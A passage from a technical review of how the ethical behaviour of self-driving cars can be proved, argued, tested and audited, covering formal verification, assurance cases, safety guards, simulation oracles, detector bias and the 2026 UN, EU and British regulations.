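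*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes using a model checker to find contradictions between traffic rules before any vehicle has to obey them. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates the UK's junction rules into a restricted form of English that simulated vehicles can query. The duty to stop at a stop sign is easy to express in this form, but more nuanced terms are harder. The ethical content of a traffic code tends to lie in those terms, such as the duty to be considerate.

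### Learned driving systems

These proofs depend on a program made of explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends building vehicles so that such a component makes the high-level decisions. Many developers have instead trained end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands and no separate component holds the ethical ranking. Dennis and Fisher thought in 2024 that formal verification of purely learned ethical behaviour might not yet be possible.

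Researchers can now prove some narrower properties. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies bound propagation to an end-to-end steering network in poor visibility. The method takes a range of values for every pixel and calculates the range of outputs each layer could produce. If one unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives limits on the steering command for every image within the pixel ranges, including unrecorded images.

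Bad visibility is hard to describe as a set of pixel ranges. A set that represents fog as an even loss of contrast, for example, may leave out the glare of headlights. Limits on steering are also weak evidence of ethical behaviour, because a car can hold its lane perfectly and still hit someone standing in it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds formal verification of these systems much less developed than benchmarking, and public evidence for their safety still consists mainly of benchmark scores.

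### Following one commitment through an assurance case

Engineers can argue for a claim about the whole vehicle even when they cannot prove it. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander extend the safety case to ethics. Their top claim is that the vehicle behaves, and will continue to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. Five supporting claims concern the developers' professional conduct, the choice of ethical requirements, the translation of those requirements into a design, the evidence that the vehicle meets them, and behaviour that emerges after release.

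One of their examples is a developer that wants its vehicles to be much safer for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers are. The table follows this commitment through the case. Most of the details are invented. The last column gives a possible defeater (a reason for doubt) for each step.

| Claim | For this commitment | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers act professionally | Engineers report every failed pedestrian test | Audit records | Someone removed failed tests as "sensor faults" |
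| The ethics are specified and fit local norms | The groups to protect, and by how much | Regulations, public consultation | The consultation reached no wheelchair users |
| The design keeps the intent | Set the detector to miss fewer people, at the cost of more false alarms | Design documents that trace each requirement | False alarms put a protected group at risk |
| The vehicle meets the requirements | It detects 99.9% of pedestrians at 60 metres | Test results | All the test pedestrians were adults in daylight |
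| Emergent behaviour is under control | Updates do not weaken detection | Monitoring after release | The monitoring records only crashes |

A defeater can undermine an assurance argument even if all the evidence is true. For example, every result from the daylight tests could be correct without showing how the vehicle would behave around children at dusk.

The defeater in the design row comes from a trade-off that Menon and Alexander describe. A more sensitive detector misses fewer people, but it also makes the car brake for objects that are not there. If the vehicle behind is a motorcycle, sudden braking endangers its rider, whom the commitment was also meant to protect. The developer could answer with data on rear-end collisions, adjust the detector, or admit that the commitment favours pedestrians over motorcyclists.

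Menon and Alexander place a "risk profile" between the principle and the design. It states which risks the developer reduces first and which it allows to rise in exchange. British law requires developers to make overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while spreading the remaining risk differently, and the developer must state in the profile which one it chose. For example, if human drivers impose a risk of 10 units on pedestrians and 4 on passengers, a design that takes 3 units off each leaves them at 7 and 1, while one that aims for equal risk leaves both at 4. The total is 8 either way, and both designs satisfy the European expert group's rule that no category may face more risk than before.

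The template does not force the developer to choose well. An earlier manuscript by Menon and Alexander describes a company that wants fewer crashes for the sake of its reputation, and so tunes its cars to drive smoothly even though they will occasionally miss an object. They deliberately allow such motives in the template so that people outside the company can see them. The company must still justify its ethics against social norms, but the template contains no test for whether that justification succeeds. Menon and Alexander left applying the template to a real vehicle for future work.

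### Proof and argument compared

Menon and Alexander give two reasons not to rely on formal verification alone. Proving properties of an entire vehicle has historically cost too much, and a proof shows only that a system matches its specification, which may itself be wrong or out of date. Better tools could remove the first objection but not the second, as the smart home example shows.

A proof leaves less room for disagreement than an assurance case. Anyone who accepts the aircraft model and the formulas has to accept the result, because the checker visited every state. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether 10,000 detection tests are enough to support a claim about pedestrians. But an assurance case can cover matters outside the model, including cameras, staff training and software updates. It can also use a proof about the planner as evidence for one of its claims. The case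 must then also claim that the model matches the car, and engineers have to support this with tests.

### Putting a proved layer around a learned planner

Engineers can use proof in a vehicle with a learned planner without proving anything about the planner itself. They can put a simpler layer between the planner and the controls and let it override the planner. If they prove that this layer always prevents a collision, the planner's mistakes matter much less. How much protection this gives depends on how the layer gets its information about what is on the road.

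*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that applies written traffic rules to the output of a learned driving network. The guard can hold the car at a red light that the network detected but would otherwise have driven through. However, the guard relies on the same network to detect objects, so it cannot brake for a pedestrian the network misses.

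*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that requires a majority of several independent perception systems to confirm each object near the car's path. This helps when one system makes a mistake that the others do not share. If low sun blinds all of them, they all report an empty road and the monitor does not detect the error.

A better-protected design gives the safety layer its own sensor and a simple algorithm that engineers can analyse. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on a lidar detector (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) that is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

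y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detector does not have to recognise what the obstacle is. This matters because *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal crash in which the software had classed a pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle.

The formula also shows whom the guarantee leaves out. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find a standing adult of 1.7 metres at up to 80 metres, a toddler of 80 centimetres at up to 35 metres, and a person lying 30 centimetres high on the road at up to 10 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it is guaranteed to stop for the adult from about 100 km/h, for the toddler from 64 km/h and for the fallen person from only 30 km/h. A maker could therefore truthfully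 advertise a proof that its cars avoid pedestrians at 60 km/h, although the proof does not cover someone who has collapsed in the road. Because the layer does not classify what it detects, it also cannot enforce a promise to leave cyclists more room than other traffic.

Other researchers try to include perception errors in the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines a statistical bound on the errors with a formal analysis of how the system moves. In a simple version, engineers might compare a camera's estimates with true positions in a large sample and find that 95% of the errors are below 40 centimetres. They would then prove that the car keeps a safe gap for any error up to that size. Because errors vary with the situation, the paper's method sets different bounds for different states, such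 as when an object is near or far.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if road conditions resemble those in the sample. It can also hide unequal treatment. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in the sample, the camera could misplace every one of them by a metre and the 95% bound would still hold. To support a commitment to protect all road users equally, engineers would need a separate bound for each group, with enough recordings of each to calculate it.

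## Tests in simulation and on components

A proof applies only to a model of the vehicle, so engineers also have to test the software itself. They do much of this in simulation, where they can repeat the same encounter with a cyclist thousands of times without injuring anyone when the software fails.

A test has four parts. The scenario specifies the road, the weather and the movements of other road users. The system under test may be a complete ADS or a single component, such as a pedestrian detector. A measurement records what happened, and an oracle, which can be a formula or a person, turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. In an overtaking test, the scenario might be a cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a straight road. The measurement would then be the smallest gap between car and cyclist, and the oracle would be a rule that any gap below 1.5 metres fails.

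A simulator stores the true position of every object, so a test can catch a car that passes too close to a cyclist because its camera gave the wrong position. This works only if the simulated camera produces the same errors as the real one.

Tests of ethical behavior are difficult mainly because of the oracle, the means of deciding whether the car passed. People can agree on a principle and still disagree about whether the car followed it.

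### Oracles that people can correct

In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues propose starting with a provisional oracle and letting the people affected correct it. Their example is a car that meets an ambulance. Blocking the ambulance scores −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The oracle fails the car if its action scores worse than the best available action by more than a tolerance ε.

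Suppose the car blocks the ambulance when it could have made room by scraping a parked car. Blocking falls short of the best action by 0.5, so the car fails if the tolerance ε is below 0.5 and passes otherwise. If it could have made room only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance was the best action, and the car passes whatever the tolerance.

Scoring actions in this way follows deontological ethics. Akintunde and colleagues also give two other templates. The consequentialist template adds up the effects on everyone in the scene, and the one based on virtue ethics compares the car with a "robotic saint". Testers could build the saint from driving logs, using accidents as negative examples, but like any system that learns from drivers, it could reproduce their bad habits.

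After the tests, reviewers from the affected groups look at a selection of passes and failures. Failures alone would show them only where the oracle is too strict, not where it passes bad driving. They mark the verdicts they disagree with, a learning program adjusts the oracle, and the cycle repeats until they have no more objections to the verdicts. The car may still be failing most of the tests at that point.

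The framework does not settle disagreements between groups. Each group may train its own oracle, so a cyclists' association and a taxi operator could test the same car and reach opposite verdicts. A manufacturer that reported passing would need to say whose oracle it used. Akintunde and colleagues do not test the proposal on a vehicle in this paper, so it is unknown how many rounds of review an oracle would need, or whether reviewers would eventually have no more objections.

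### Driving rules as automatic checks

Where a written rule exists, testers can turn it into an assertion, a logical condition that a computer checks against the record of a drive. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) does this for parts of the UK Highway Code. The code tells drivers not to get too close to a vehicle they intend to overtake. The corresponding assertion requires the gap to the vehicle ahead to exceed the car's stopping distance whenever the car overlaps the centre line. The paper's formula for stopping distance, fitted to the code's table, gives about 17 metres at 25 mph. The team had to choose this meaning of "too close" because the code does not specify it.

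Another rule requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead" before an overtake. Harper and colleagues simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. They varied the distance between the two moving cars when the overtake began. In one run the overtaking car got past safely, in another the two cars came within a metre of each other, and in the last they crashed head-on.

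The distance a driver needs to overtake depends on their driving style, so the team calculated it for relaxed, nominal and aggressive styles and checked each run against all three.

| Run | Distance at the start | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 36 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car followed the same path in every run, close to the nominal style. A tester who assumed the aggressive style would have marked the near miss as a pass, because an aggressive driver would have had room, while one who assumed the relaxed style would have failed a safe overtake. Harper and colleagues suggest that testers, who often have no access to the car's plans, may have to assume the most cautious style. That protects the public but also fails some good driving.

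A single check at the start of a manoeuvre may not be enough. Harper and colleagues analysed a video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake on a road where a dip and a bend hid an oncoming car. All four assertions held for about six seconds, then three failed simultaneously when the car came into view. The verdict briefly returned to a pass because of light rain and the small image of the distant car. The oracle can use true positions in simulation, but on the road it has to rely on sensors, so their errors affect its verdicts.

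An outside observer cannot always tell whether a car is following a rule. Under the Highway Code, drivers should use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot before they move out. If the blind spot was empty, a car that never checked it would drive exactly like one that did. Harper and colleagues conclude that the software would have to report what it had perceived and decided. Testers could also put a motorcycle in the blind spot, though this would show only whether the car reacted on that occasion.

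### Measuring who carries the risk

Assertions suit rules about a manoeuvre, but testing a principle about fairness requires measuring how much risk the car imposes on each person. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that estimates this risk for every trajectory it considers and aims to distribute it fairly. They based the planner on the 20 recommendations of the European expert group and analysed its ethical principles in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They believed it was the first such planner to follow those recommendations and work in traffic situations generally.

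The planner weighs several principles, including keeping total risk low, protecting whoever is worst off and treating people equally. These can conflict. Suppose one trajectory puts 2 units of risk on a cyclist and 2 on the passenger, and another puts 3 on the cyclist and none on the passenger. The second has the lower total, but the first is more equal and better for the person at greatest risk. The weights given to the principles determine which one the car takes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that critics said some of the planner's principles could directly oppose each other and that the team had taken some out of context.

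The same paper points out that most planners calculate risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view, or assume that it is the same for everyone. When a car passes very close to a cyclist at 30 km/h, the risk is close to zero for the passenger but serious for the cyclist. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users. A tester should also calculate risk from each of these perspectives, and should not rely on the risk figures of the planner under test, which may be wrong.

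### A supervisor based on human reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, added a monitor to an ordinary planner. The monitor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a driver who wants to arrive soon, a cyclist who wants to feel safe, and a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must look for a new trajectory.

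The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds spent within 12 metres of a cyclist. After that it is

R = e^(−0.2(t − 10))

where t is the number of seconds behind the cyclist. The cyclist's comfort score starts to fall after five seconds with the car less than 8 metres away. Suryana and colleagues based the distances and times on studies of drivers and cyclists, but they say the constants can be adjusted.

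The monitor was tested in one simulated scenario, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the monitor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the car took 18 seconds. The driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, so the planner relaxed its penalty for entering the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist. All the scores then returned to 1.

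Whether the car with the monitor behaved more ethically depends on the principle used to judge it. The car overtook because its driver was impatient. Bonnefon and colleagues would let a car break a traffic rule for safety but not for efficiency, so this run looks like a failure under their recommendation, even though the cyclist no longer had a car close behind. In another study, experts interviewed by Suryana's team preferred the car to overtake gently and return promptly to its lane.

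The scores also cannot provide an independent check on the manoeuvre, because they triggered it. Under the published formula, a car two metres over the centre line gets a policymaker score of 0.67, which is also below the threshold, so the monitor would flag the manoeuvre it had prompted. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor detects conflicts between people's reasons without resolving them, and that it does not capture how drivers judge whether they can pass with oncoming traffic. An obvious next test would add an oncoming car to see whether the driver's falling score causes the planner to choose a worse overtake.

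### Learning what people would accept

Suryana's team wrote its scoring functions by hand. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, try to estimate the function from judgements, while running as few expensive tests as possible. They call it an ethical compliance function and split it in two:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here x is a scenario, g(x) gives the measurable results, such as cost or damage, and h converts them into a value that reflects somebody's preferences. SEED-SET learns g from simulations. It learns h by showing a judge two sets of results and asking which is preferable, because people find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one.

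Both parts are Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to every prediction. The program can therefore choose next the scenarios that seem likely to be most informative or to produce the preferred results. In an overtaking test, it might stop simulating three-metre gaps that every judge accepts and concentrate on gaps around 1.5 metres in a crosswind.

Nobody has yet shown that SEED-SET would work for self-driving vehicles, because its trials did not involve driving. Parashar and colleagues tried it on placing generators in two electricity grids, on a simulated firefighting drone, and on a route planner for a city with schools and busy pedestrian areas. The route planner is the closest of these to a road vehicle, but it only chooses streets. In these trials, SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as competing methods. Its advantage was greatest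 in complicated problems, such as a grid with 40 adjustable settings.

In all these trials, GPT-4o, a language model, acted as the judge in place of the people affected, using preferences set out in the prompt. For the larger grid, it had to choose the design that better served neglected areas, or the cheaper design if the two were within 0.5 points of each other. For the drone, it had to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a higher risk of the fire spreading, because the testers were looking for difficult cases. A high score in the drone trials therefore indicates a difficult test and is not evidence that the drone behaved well.

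The team then measured success with a formula it had written to match the prompt. The trials therefore show that SEED-SET can efficiently find what a prompt describes, but not that the people concerned would agree with the judge.

Parashar and colleagues checked whether the judge was consistent. They varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers and the model itself, and the average score stayed between 5.23 and 5.40, with a standard deviation of almost 0.6. However, consistent scores can still be wrong. In another trial, the model had to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a grid operator, a community advocate and a market operator. When the team removed cost from the operator's list of concerns, the preferred designs became more expensive and served neglected areas better. This was a sensible response to the list, but no real operator or advocate had written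 the list.

The only comparison with human data used a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne. After seeing 12 travellers' details, the model picked out profiles of people likely to fly. Their average travel time was close to that of the real air travellers (115 against 125), but their average waiting time was almost double (87 against 47). The team attributes the difference in waiting time to its simulator. Predicting who will fly is also a different task from judging what is fair.

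A language model could still be useful for assessing cars because, unlike an assertion, it can apply a phrase like "considerate overtaking" to thousands of recordings. Testers would first have to compare its verdicts with those of cyclists and pedestrians who had watched a sample of the same recordings. They would also need to check that the manufacturer had not trained the car on the same model's preferences, since the car would then have been trained to satisfy the model assessing it. Another limitation of SEED-SET is that the tester must list every relevant measurement in advance. If nobody records how long a car followed a cyclist, even a better judge cannot take it into account.

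### A military benchmark and its scoring

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help build tests and fixed thresholds to decide whether a system passes. It starts from the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and breaks these five principles down into 135 observable behaviours. In one example, a drone passes the vehicle detection test if it recognises a vehicle in at least half of the frames where one is visible.

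Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on one simulated military drone, which searched for targets in 215 configurations of the environment. The drone recognised civilians and enemy vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy configurations. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The result is relevant to cars because it shows that a system can detect people well without taking them into account. A car could likewise pass every pedestrian detection test and still drive too fast past a bus stop.

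Failing a test can raise a drone's REBAR score, so a manufacturer that published only the score could benefit from the failure. When the drone passes a test, it earns a score equal to the test's difficulty. A failed test doesn't count toward the score but lowers a separate confidence figure. In the paper's worked example, a drone that passes three tests scores 30, the difficulty of the easiest one, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test but passes the other two, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 66%.

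The difficulty ratings have a similar weakness, because each one is set by the mildest condition in the scenario. In the published example for vehicle detection, a search in the densest fog rates only 10 out of 100 if it is not raining. This rule stops a system from earning a high rating for a test that was hard in only one respect, but it also makes some hard tests look easy.

### Whether detectors see everyone equally

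A car cannot protect all road users equally if it detects some of them less reliably. Testers can check for this without driving, by running a detector on photographs in which people have labelled each pedestrian's age group and skin tone. Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors this way in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and about 7.5 points higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. The rates for men and women differed by about 1 point.

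These were research models that worked from camera images. Many robotaxis also use lidar, which does not depend on skin tone in the same way, and manufacturers have since replaced their detectors. The figures therefore do not describe any particular car on the road today, but they are a good reason to require every manufacturer to report results separately for each group.

A gap in detection rates measured on photographs may be larger or smaller than the gap in traffic, where a car records each pedestrian in many frames. If a detector missed 40% of children and 20% of adults in each frame, independently of the other frames, it would miss a child ten times in a row about once in 10,000 encounters and an adult about once in 10 million. Both risks are small, but the child's is about a thousand times the adult's, compared with twice in a single frame. In practice, misses are rarely independent.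 If a child is half hidden behind a parked car, the detector may fail in all ten frames for the same reason.

Testers can check whether a car drives differently around different pedestrians by running the whole driving system through the same simulated scene twice and changing only the pedestrian. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which compares related runs, so testers do not need to know the ideal behaviour in either one. If only the pedestrian's skin tone changes, the car should brake at the same point and leave the same distance. If a child replaces an adult, the car should fail only if it treats the child worse, because the European expert group allows extra care around vulnerable people. The simulator has to render skin, clothing and street lighting accurately, or a difference between the runs may come from a flaw in the graphics. Crash rates by type of road user could later confirm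 the result in real traffic.

### Whether the simulated situations are fair

Developers often search for failures by making other simulated vehicles behave as awkwardly as possible. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many of the resulting crashes reveal little about the car under test, because the car could not have handled the situation. They call this false rejection. They collected the following figures from earlier analyses of simulated crashes.

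| Test method | Crashes | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting points, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 |
| Carla Leaderboard scenarios | 104 | 25 |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 |

Counting crashes can also mislead because many of them may be near-duplicates. A method called DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The rest differed in details that should not have affected the car.

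The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs when a car passes a test without having to do anything. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that joins a main road at the same speed as an approaching vehicle. If their distances from the junction differ by more than 10 metres, the two will miss each other even when the car's software ignores the other vehicle. An overtaking test with a cyclist on a separate path three metres away would be just as uninformative. Li and colleagues therefore want tests in which a car that doesn't adapt will fail.

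They calculate the hardest fair version of such a test from the car's abilities. Suppose a car needs four seconds to reach the junction and the limit on the main road is 50 km/h. A vehicle travelling at the limit covers 56 metres in that time, so the car can go first only if the other vehicle is at least that far away. The car must also be able to stop behind any queue beyond the junction. Tests just outside these limits are demanding but possible, while inside them the car should wait.

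Li and colleagues applied this method to eight openly available driving systems, four built from separate modules and four trained end to end. They found that passing a hard test did not guarantee passing an easier one. All four end-to-end systems sometimes crashed in an easier version of a situation they had already handled. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenario types. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. One end-to-end system, LMDrive, merged in front of a vehicle 35 metres away but waited when the team added a second vehicle behind that one, although the addition should have made no difference.

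Seven of the eight also braked inconsistently. When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it needed from the same speed when it had started braking at 30. A tester who saw it stop safely from 30 could not assume that it would stop in the same space from 27.5. Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot provide strong guarantees unless developers design their systems to behave consistently, and they doubt that anyone can ensure this for end-to-end systems. Their results come from open systems in simulation and may not apply to commercial robotaxis. Still, a regulator who tests only a sample of hard cases should ask for evidence that the car also passes the easier ones in between.

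Their idea of a fair test is too narrow for testing ethical behavior, however. They assume that everyone else obeys traffic law, and they don't count a crash as the car's failure if another road user caused it. But the car could sometimes have avoided such a crash, and published principles protect people who make mistakes, including a child who runs into the road.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 23 metres to stop, so an oracle that forbids any collision would fail every car. An oracle that measured impact speed would be more useful, because it would distinguish a car that braked after half a second and hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h from one that did not react and hit them at 50. Testers could also start the scenario ten seconds earlier to check whether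 the car avoids such situations, as the German Ethics Commission demands.

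## Audits of manufacturers by regulators

Manufacturers produce most of the proofs and test results described so far, and regulators have to decide whether to accept them. In the European Union, an authority examines each vehicle model before anyone may sell it, a procedure called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under new UN rules on automated driving, written to suit both systems, regulators would rely mainly on auditing the manufacturer and its evidence.

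### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type approval authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under Regulation No. 26.

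Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, because member countries have six months to object from the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. In early July, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month away, which the notice shows was too early. No authority can approve a vehicle under the regulation until it takes effect, so nobody yet knows how strict the audits will be.

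The global technical regulation does not change any country's law by itself, because each government decides how much of it to adopt. In January, China's representative told the drafting group that the country's regulation follows the draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

### What an auditor examines

The Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting explained that the two texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer must also show that its test methods are credible. An auditor can examine these in order, as each builds on the one before. The invented example of a company that promises to leave cyclists a 1.5-metre gap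 shows what each one adds.

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding hazards, approving changes and deciding on releases. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the system must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo periodic internal and external audits. An auditor might ask whether a safety engineer could have blocked the last change to the overtaking software.

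The auditor then turns to the tests. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and drives on real roads, and understand the limits of their simulators. If the simulated car passes a cyclist at 1.6 metres and the real car passes at 1.3 metres in the same manoeuvre on a track, the auditor should disregard the simulated results, however many there are. The draft's rules on simulation even cover the qualifications of the staff who run the tools, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade body, complained about to the American regulator.

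The safety case comes third because it depends on the other two. It has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, which the manufacturer must describe in detail. An authority that doubts a claim in the safety case, such as that the sensors detect cyclists in time, may ask for a demonstration or more tests. The authority could also ask who bears the remaining risk, which Menon and Alexander designed their ethical version of the safety case to reveal.

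Finally, the auditor checks how the company plans to monitor its cars, investigate incidents and report them. There are no data from service yet, so the auditor can only judge the plan. The company's definition of an incident is important. The draft's reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. Passing a cyclist at 90 centimetres without touching anyone meets neither threshold, even though it breaks the company's promise.

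Software updates can make an audit out of date. According to a document on AI that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a retrained system counts as a new version, and the company has to validate it again and submit it for a new assessment. Practitioners in a study discussed below asked how to reuse safety evidence when the software changes so quickly.

### What the UN rules require of the car

Some clauses of the draft require the ADS to avoid causing collisions, comply with traffic rules, and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. The draft's general standard is that an ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

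The manufacturer has considerable freedom to decide what that driver can do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposed text that asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard, without presuming that any one approach is better than the others.

Suppose a child runs out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. One manufacturer assumes that a competent driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 37 metres to stop and hits the child at about 33 km/h. Another manufacturer assumes the same braking but a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, so its driver stops after 26.5 metres. A car that hits the child at 30 km/h does better than the first driver and worse than the second. An auditor who accepts each company's benchmark would therefore pass the car if the first company had built it and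 fail it if the second had.

The drafters have also had to decide how much a car may disrupt other drivers. The regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic. A proposed revision of the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that a car may still join a motorway from a slip road or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. Without this clarification, a car could comply only by never making other drivers adjust. ISO 39003 includes a similar principle about supporting the flow of traffic, but leaves the assessor to decide how much disruption is acceptable.

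Experts also disagreed about whom the rules should protect. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects under this definition. The group agreed to discuss the proposal further in July. Including animals would also make duties to all road users harder to interpret, because the same duty would apply to children and pigeons.

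### Numbers in EU law

EU Regulation 2022/1426 combines audits with numerical thresholds. Its assessment has five parts: the scenarios to consider, an audit of the safety concept and management system, tests of the most relevant scenarios, the credibility of simulations, and the system for in-service reporting.

One threshold covers a road user who moves into the car's lane. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

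t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other road user, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary car the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. If a car at 50 km/h approaches a cyclist riding at 20 km/h in the same direction, t is 0.94 seconds, or about 8 metres. The car must therefore avoid a cyclist who swerves into its lane 8 metres ahead, as long as the cyclist was visible for 0.72 seconds beforehand.

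The value of β for vehicles with standing passengers, such as buses, reflects an ethical choice. If another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes that the bus brakes at only 2.4 metres per second squared, presumably because harder braking could throw passengers to the floor. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, it assumes 6. The regulation thus allows more danger to the passengers to protect someone outside who has no bodywork around them. A tester can check this trade-off much more easily than a general promise to protect everyone.

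The thresholds also don't cover everyone. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h, but a child running into the road moves faster than 5 km/h. If the car can no longer avoid such a child, it may try to reduce the severity of the collision instead, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. If a pedestrian was hidden from view, the car must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

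The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for the vehicle's overall safety, but a company can use a different measure if it can justify one. To show with 95% confidence that it met this limit, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars driving ten hours a day about eight years. Before approval, the company can therefore only argue that its vehicles will meet the limit. During the drafting, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for the minimum level of safety to cover serious injuries explicitly as well as deaths, and for the standard to become stricter over time. A company could meet a limit on deaths alone even if serious injuries to cyclists rose.

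### The British route

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes three stages of oversight under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, which would include the UN regulation. Authorisation then determines whether the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" without a driver. After that, a regulator monitors safety data and can impose sanctions, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. The government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation.

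The Act requires a statement of safety principles for the second stage. Ministers must frame it so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that British roads become safer overall. The department published a draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Its ten principles ask self-driving vehicles to:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
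2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

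The minister must have "particular regard" to these principles when authorising a vehicle, which is weaker than a duty to refuse any vehicle that fails one of them. The minister must also report each year on how far the whole fleet's performance is consistent with them.

The sixth principle in the British draft comes closest to the European expert group's rule that no category of road user may face more risk than under conventional driving, but it asks vehicles to avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians and 200 car occupants over a given distance, and automated vehicles would injure 110 and 80. Total injuries fall from 300 to 190, but the risk to pedestrians rises by a tenth. The European rule forbids this, while the British draft requires somebody to decide whether a tenth is disproportionate. The department's commentary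 is stricter than its principle, stating that safer roads should not come at the expense of any group.

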